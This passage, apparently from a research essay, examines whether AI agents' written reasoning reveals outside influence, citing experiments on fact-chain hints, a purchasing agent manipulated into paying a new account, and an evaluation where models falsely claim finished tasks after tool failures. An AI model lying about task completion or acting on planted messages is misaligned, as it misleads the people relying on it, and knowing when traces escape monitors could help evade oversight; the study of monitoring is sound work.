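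Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested this on their passing remarks by replacing plain statements with chains of facts. In a simplified example, a statement about an airline becomes three facts: one company operates the airline under licence, a second handles its baggage and passengers on the ground, and the second has paid a fine for withholding overtime pay. The real chains were longer, with the links scattered through the prompt. For the remarks they could convert, detection rose from 12 to 51 per cent. It rose from 6 to 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 but hardly changed for Grok 3 Mini. Most of the models had to reason in writing once a chain reached six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 didn't have to until it reached 15. As models improve, fewer influences may be complicated enough to appear in the trace.

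An agent doesn't need to reason to believe the sentence "finance has already confirmed the change", or to give way to urgency or flattery. Guan and colleagues found something similar in an evaluation where the model's tools fail and it may pretend to have finished the task. The traces showed no sign of the deception, probably because a simple lie doesn't need any reasoning. Most persuasion seems not to need it either. The trace may still mention the influence, as the better hint results show, but this depends on habits of the model that training or a new system prompt can change.

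There are exceptions. A manipulator who leads the agent through a long series of concessions may make it do substantial reasoning. The concessions are also in the message log, so the monitor can find them even if the trace omits them. On a long job, a false belief about the account would probably also appear in the agent's notes, though perhaps without its source.

Sometimes the action itself shows that a message influenced the agent. The purchasing agent paid into the new account, whose number it could have learned only from the supplier's message. The trace may still omit why the agent trusted that message. If the agent were instead choosing between two suppliers, and one had slipped in a remark about the other's labour practices, the order would not show whether the remark had affected the choice.
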